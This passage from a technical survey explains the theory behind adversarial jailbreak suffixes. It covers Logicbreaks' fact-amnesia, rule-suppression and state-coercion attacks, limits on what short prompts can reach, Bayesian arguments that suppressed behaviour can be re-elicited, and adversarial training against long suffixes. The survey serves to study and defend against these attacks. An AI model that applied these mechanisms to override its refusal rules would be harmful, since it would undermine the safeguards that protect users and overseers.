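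*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the fixed ratios hold only within one layer. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that trained prefixes considerably changed the attention patterns of real language models, and that the change grew with the prefix's length relative to the input.

Petrov and colleagues warn that their result for prefixes may not carry over fully to strings placed after the request. A prefix contributes the same vectors whatever follows it, but the tokens of an adversarial suffix attend to the request, so the string part $o_S$ can differ from one request to the next. The mixing formula still holds, but it doesn't explain how a universal string can produce a useful $o_S$ for many different requests.

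### Rule-following as step-by-step inference

Xue, Khare and colleagues (2024), in *Logicbreaks*, built a small model in which a suffix overrides explicit instructions. The instructions are rules of the form "if P and Q, then R". At each step, the model applies every rule whose conditions hold and adds the conclusions to its known facts, until nothing new follows.

As a made-up example, take two known facts: the request is about explosives (A), and the user wants instructions (B). There are three rules:

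- If B, then the reply would give instructions (C).
- If A and C, then the reply would be dangerous (D).
- If D, then refuse (E).

The correct sequence is {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, D}, and finally {A, B, C, D, E}, which includes the refusal.

Xue and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can carry out this process. The transformer represents the known facts as a row of 0s and 1s. Attention finds the rules that apply and adds their conclusions to the row, and the MLP then rounds every entry to 0 or 1. In the example, the row starts as (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for A and B. The first step adds (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) for C, which gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 0).

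The weakness is that the model adds numbers where logic would use "or". Once something is true, no further statement can make it false in this kind of logic, but a negative number can cancel a 1 in a sum. If a suffix contributes −5 to the entry for A, the first step gives (−4, 1, 1, 0, 0), which the MLP rounds to (0, 1, 1, 0, 0). The model has forgotten that the request is about explosives. Xue and colleagues describe three attacks of this kind:

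| Attack | What the suffix adds | Resulting sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fact amnesia | A large negative value for A | {A, B} → {B, C} → {B, C} |
| Rule suppression | A counter-rule, "if D, then minus E" | {A, B} → {A, B, C} → {A, B, C, D} → {A, B, C, D} |
| State coercion | A large positive value for "agree" (F) and large negative values for everything else | {A, B} → {F} |

Under fact amnesia, the model never infers that the reply would be dangerous, whereas under rule suppression it does but still doesn't refuse. The two possibilities for real models are similar: the harm signal is lost, or it is present but doesn't lead to refusal.

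The three attacks cover every way of breaking the rules. Xue and colleagues proved that a sequence is correct exactly when it keeps all known facts, uses every rule that applies, and adds nothing unsupported. Each attack violates a different condition.

The theorems assume hand-built weights and prompts below a fixed length. The suffixes are vectors with negative entries, which may not correspond to any real token. The rules also have to be in the prompt, as when a system prompt forbids a topic. But a chat model's usual refusals come from safety training, which Xue and colleagues explicitly leave out.

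### How far attacks on trained models match

Xue and colleagues first tried the theoretical suffixes on small transformers that had learned the logic task from data. Fact amnesia and rule suppression worked well, especially when the suffix repeated its main part. State coercion failed, although it pushed different prompts towards similar states.

They then fine-tuned three GPT-2 models on Minecraft crafting recipes, such as "If I have Wool, then I can create String", and used GCG to search for suffixes made of real tokens. A strict test required the whole reply to match the predicted failure, and a looser one required only that the targeted steps be missing.

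| Attack on GPT-2 | Strict success | Looser success |
|---|---|---|
| Fact amnesia | 14–21% | 37–45% |
| Rule suppression | 11–29% | 21–46% |
| State coercion | 100% | not measured |

State coercion went from failing to working every time. On average, more than half of the distinctive words in the false reply also appeared in the suffix, and replacing those words in the suffix with "and" cut success to between 2% and 10%. Xue and colleagues think this matches the theory, in which the suffix contains large values for the state it imposes. But GPT-2 may have copied the words from the suffix, which requires no false state in a chain of reasoning.

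Some evidence suggests that the suffixes changed GPT-2's internal representations as well as its wording. Xue and colleagues trained linear probes to read the set of craftable items from its activations. When a suffix was present, the probes tended to recover the attacker's false set instead of the true one.

The closest match for rule suppression is in attention. In layer 6, successful suffixes reduced attention to the targeted rule from 0.95 to 0.30, from 1.00 to 0.29 and from 0.88 to 0.08 in the three models. However, the suffixes found by search seem to take attention away from the rule, while the hand-built attack cancels the rule's conclusion.

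Xue and colleagues therefore proved another theorem, which comes closer to explaining the suffixes found by search. If a certain block of the head's weight matrix is invertible, then for any rule, some vector scores higher than that rule. Under the mixing formula, a high enough score leaves the rule with little weight. The condition on the weights is fairly mild, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real vocabulary contains a token with such a vector.

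The evidence from chat models is more limited. Xue and colleagues wrote 15 prompts for Llama-3-8B, each containing a rule, and added a plain sentence telling the model to forget its instructions. Attention to the rule fell in most layers, for example from 0.98 to 0.44 in layer 16. Any added sentence would take some attention away from the rule, and this one also has an obvious meaning, so we can infer little about gibberish strings from the test. Xue and colleagues call the connection between their theory and large models only correlational.

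*Logicbreaks* is most useful for explaining how a string could override a written rule. *Attention Is Where You Attack* shows attention shifting away from safety instructions in Mistral and Llama-3, which is a plausible example of this in larger models.

### What a short prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treated prompting as a problem in control theory, the study of how an input can steer a system to a desired state. They asked which outputs an attention layer can't produce, no matter which $k$ extra tokens someone chooses.

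The limit follows from the mixing formula. Suppose the output should point in a chosen direction, and $q$ is the length of the part of $o_R$ at right angles to it. The request contributes $(1-w)\,q$ in this unwanted direction, and the string has to cancel it. If no token can contribute a vector longer than $L$, the string can cancel at most $wL$. Success therefore requires $(1-w)\,q \le wL$, which rearranges to

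$$q \;\le\; \frac{Z_S}{Z_R}\,L \;\le\; \frac{k\,e^{s_{\max}}}{Z_R}\,L$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest score a string token can have. In the earlier example $Z_R$ is 110.8. With $L$ = 1 and three tokens that can score up to 6, the string could cancel an unwanted part of length up to about 10.9. If no token could score above 0, even 20 tokens could cancel only 0.18.

Bhargava and colleagues calculate $s_{\max}$ and $L$ from the layer's weight matrices and the longest possible token vectors. Real models have a finite vocabulary, so token vectors have a maximum length. But the theorem covers only one attention layer, and its limit may be far too loose, because real tokens may all score well below the maximum. The theorem can only rule outputs out, because meeting its condition doesn't guarantee that a working prompt exists.

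Bhargava and colleagues tested which outputs prompts can produce by searching for up to ten tokens that, placed before a snippet of Wikipedia text, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. They used GCG for all but the shortest prompts.

| Target token | Reached with at most ten tokens | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The real next token | Over 97% | Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B, Llama-7B |
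| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | At least 85% | Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B, Llama-7B |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46% | Falcon-7B |

The true shares may be higher, because a search can miss a prompt that works. For the target tokens that the search did reach in the last test, the number of prompt tokens required hardly depended on how unlikely the target was at first. A few of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer.

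These results make it unsurprising that some string can get a chat model to begin its reply with "Sure". If safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, controlling those words would bypass much of its effect. However, the models in this study had not been trained to refuse, and the searches controlled only one token of output. The results are evidence that some strings can change how a reply begins, but they don't explain how such strings weaken refusal or why they work on other requests.

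### Bringing out abilities that a model already has

Making a token likely is easier than giving a model a new ability. In a 2023 paper, Petrov and colleagues trained a tiny transformer only to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort them in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix achieved 0% because it could not reverse the order in which the model attended to the digits.

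Another model was trained on four tasks with no indication of which one to do, so it performed each about a quarter of the time. A prefix of a single vector made it do the chosen task with 90 to 98% accuracy. In a larger model, a prefix could also combine two learned tasks, sorting the digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. Accuracy was only 1% on a new task that required the model to count repeated digits, which it had never learned to do.

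Petrov and colleagues infer that adversarial prompts succeed because safety training masks harmful abilities without removing them. If so, a GCG string only has to select an answer that pre-training made possible, and the model doesn't have to learn anything about the harmful topic from the string. This explanation fits a 20-token string well, but the experiments used toy tasks and trained vectors, not chat models and gibberish.

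Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by treating a trained model as a Bayesian predictor. In this view, a prompt is evidence about which pre-training task applies. For some target tasks, no prompt is enough and the weights must be changed.

### Why universal prompts do not explain short strings

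Other theorems seem to give prompts almost unlimited power. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function on a hypersphere as closely as desired. The core of the construction is

$$h(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\lambda \langle x,\, a_k \rangle}\, b_k$$

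Each prefix vector holds a location $a_k$ and an output $b_k$. The exponential is largest for locations close to the input $x$, so the prefix works like a table of examples in which the nearest entries determine the answer. A larger $\lambda$ makes the head concentrate on closer entries.

This doesn't contradict the 2023 result. The researchers constructed the "pretrained" weights so that the head can read the table without having to change how it attends to the rest of the input. An ordinary language model's weights come from training on text.

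The prefix length that the theorem guarantees to be sufficient is also enormous. For an error of $\varepsilon$ on an $m$-dimensional hypersphere, it grows as $\varepsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$. At $m$ = 8, the smallest dimension the theorem covers, the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the length by about $10^{114}$. Shorter prefixes may well be enough, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that 20 tokens are.

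Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that an attention layer can approximate a broad class of smooth functions, given the right prompt, even if its weights are random and untrained instead of specially constructed. The prompt consists of free vectors, and there is a trade-off between their number and their size. *Ask, and it shall be given* proved that there is a finite transformer that can compute any computable function when given a suitable prompt, but this transformer need not resemble any chat model.

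An attacker who can type only real tokens has far fewer options than one who can choose any vector. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a single token has 32,000 possible values, but there are $32{,}000^{32{,}000}$ ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token question. Petrov and colleagues used this kind of count in 2023 to show that one token can't specify every such assignment, though a single freely chosen vector can in a specially built model.

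Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, extended the theory of real-token prompts. They considered a single prompt placed before every query in a task, with its length at most polynomial in the length of the answers. For certain sets of queries, no transformer can be prompted this way to produce every possible set of answers. A prompt much shorter than the task usually adds little, while one much longer makes the model give the same answer to all queries of the same length that end in the same token.

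An adversarial suffix works despite the limit on short prompts because it doesn't have to specify the answer. The model can already produce the answer once it stops refusing. The theorem's result for long prompts doesn't explain the strings that made Qwen2.5 write about Marvel characters whatever the request. The effect is similar, but those strings were short.

Yu and colleagues also proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Finding a prompt that works well enough is also NP-hard, even for a single query. But these are worst-case results, and the proof relies on specially constructed transformers that may be much harder to search than real ones. The results therefore offer little protection in practice, and GCG finds working strings for many chat models.

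Their result on generalisation bears more directly on universal strings. For success on sample queries to carry over reliably to new ones, the number of samples has to grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Zou and colleagues fitted 20-token strings to 25 requests, which is in line with that proportion, though the theorem leaves out constants that could change the required number considerably. The guarantee can't be the whole explanation, because strings fitted to one request sometimes work on hundreds of others. Refusals of different requests probably share enough of the same internal mechanism for a string that disables one to disable many.

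### The argument that any remaining behaviour can return

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that safety training which makes a behaviour rare, but not impossible, leaves prompts that can bring it back. They describe a model's distribution over text as a mixture:

$$P = \alpha\,P_- + (1-\alpha)\,P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is a badly behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Each sentence of a prompt shifts the weights by Bayes' rule. A sentence that is ten times as likely under $P_-$ as under $P_+$ multiplies the odds of $P_-$ by ten.

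Wolf and colleagues assume that sentences drawn from $P_-$ raise the logarithm of these odds by at least $\beta$ on average. The odds then grow exponentially with the number of sentences. To bring the model's behaviour within $\varepsilon$ of the bad component's, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

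With $\log(1/\alpha)$ = 18, the bad component has a weight of about 15 in a billion. If $\beta$ = 5 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences suffice. Both values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. Generating 100 replies and keeping the best-behaved one would increase the required attack length by only $\log(100)/\beta$, or about 0.9 of a sentence. A protective system prompt increases it more, and the required length grows roughly in proportion to the length of that prompt.

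The argument assumes that the bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt, and that it remains distinguishable from the good one as the text gets longer. Both assumptions are missing from the argument's frequent summary, "any behaviour with non-zero probability can be prompted".

A model that writes a harmful sentence once in every thousand, regardless of what came before, breaks these conditions. Harm has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can raise it. The model also can't be described as a mixture in which a component with a fixed weight always behaves badly, because a run of ten harmful sentences has a probability of only $10^{-30}$, and longer runs are rarer still. The theorem therefore applies only to models whose bad behaviour comes in persistent patterns, such as a persona. Language models pick up personas from context, so the assumption is reasonable, but nobody knows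 how to extract the components from a real model and check.

Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat to behave disagreeably, drew sentences from that version, and fed them to the original model. A curve fitted to the model's predictions implied that the original model would become disagreeable after about three sentences, and it did so at around that length. The default protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The test supports the predicted dynamics for one personality trait, but not directly for refusals of harmful requests.

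In the same tests, $\beta$ was about five times as large in the chat model as in the base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that each sentence of a prompt provides stronger evidence for it.

The theorem explains readable role-play attacks and long runs of harmful examples better than it explains GCG strings. Its prompts consist of sentences typical of the bad component, while gibberish is typical of neither component. A gibberish string could still shift the odds if it were far more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$. Researchers could test this by comparing a GCG string's probability under a safe model and under a version fine-tuned to comply, with random strings as a control. If the ratio of the two probabilities didn't predict which strings work, the Bayesian account would not explain GCG strings.

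### Whether longer strings are stronger

Length alone has a modest effect in the mixing formula. Doubling the string in the first example from 20 to 40 tokens, all with a score of 0, raises $w$ only from 0.15 to 0.27. A longer string probably helps more by giving the search more positions in which to find high-scoring tokens.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied length from the defender's side. Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse requests with attack strings attached, and finding long strings for it takes a lot of computation. Fu and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which a one-layer model sees $N$ worked examples of a linear regression problem, followed by $M$ examples that an attacker has altered. They proved an upper bound on the model's error:

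$$\text{error} \;\le\; O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in each example, and $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of altered examples in training and in the attack. The last term stays the same if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows in proportion to the square root of $M_{\text{test}}$. An attack four times as long therefore needs training strings only twice as long to keep the same guarantee.

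The proof assumes linear attention, which has no softmax, so tokens don't share a fixed total of attention. As a result, three high-scoring tokens can't take over the output in the way the mixing formula allows. The proof also limits the size of each alteration, and its attacker only tries to make the answer wrong, whereas a jailbreak aims at a particular kind of answer. Chat models satisfy few of these assumptions, so the theorem is better used to make a prediction about them than to explain their behavior.

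Fu and colleagues tested the prediction on five chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Vicuna, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. They trained each model against GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked it with strings of 5 to 120 tokens. The success rate of GCG attacks correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ at more than 0.7 on every model. Training on 20-token strings reduced attack success by at least 30%, even against the longest attacks.

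This result is useful for defence, but it doesn't confirm the square root, because success would also correlate with many other ratios that rise with attack length and fall with training length, such as $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$. Comparing how well different exponents fit the data would be a better test. The pattern was also less consistent for other methods of searching for strings. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.76 for GCG and zero for GCQ, another search method.

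Lengthening the strings used in adversarial training did little to improve resistance to PAIR, an attack that uses readable prompts. On Vicuna-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 53% after training on 5-token strings and was 55% after training on 50-token strings. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that suffixes and readable attacks work through different mechanisms.

Other theoretical work studies how an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends many random variations of a request and needs only one to work. Earlier work found that success follows a power law in the number of attempts, and a 2026 analysis by Halder and colleagues added that growth becomes exponential when the number is large. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which models the attack as repeated attempts to escape from a physical trap, disputes both claims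 and suggests that the apparent change from power-law to exponential growth comes from the limited size of the datasets.

For example, if the hardest request in a dataset has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt, then once all the others have succeeded, the chance that it still hasn't succeeded after $N$ attempts is $0.999^N$. This falls exponentially, even though a larger dataset with harder requests could show a different pattern. The trap model doesn't cover GCG, where each round of the search builds on the result of the last.
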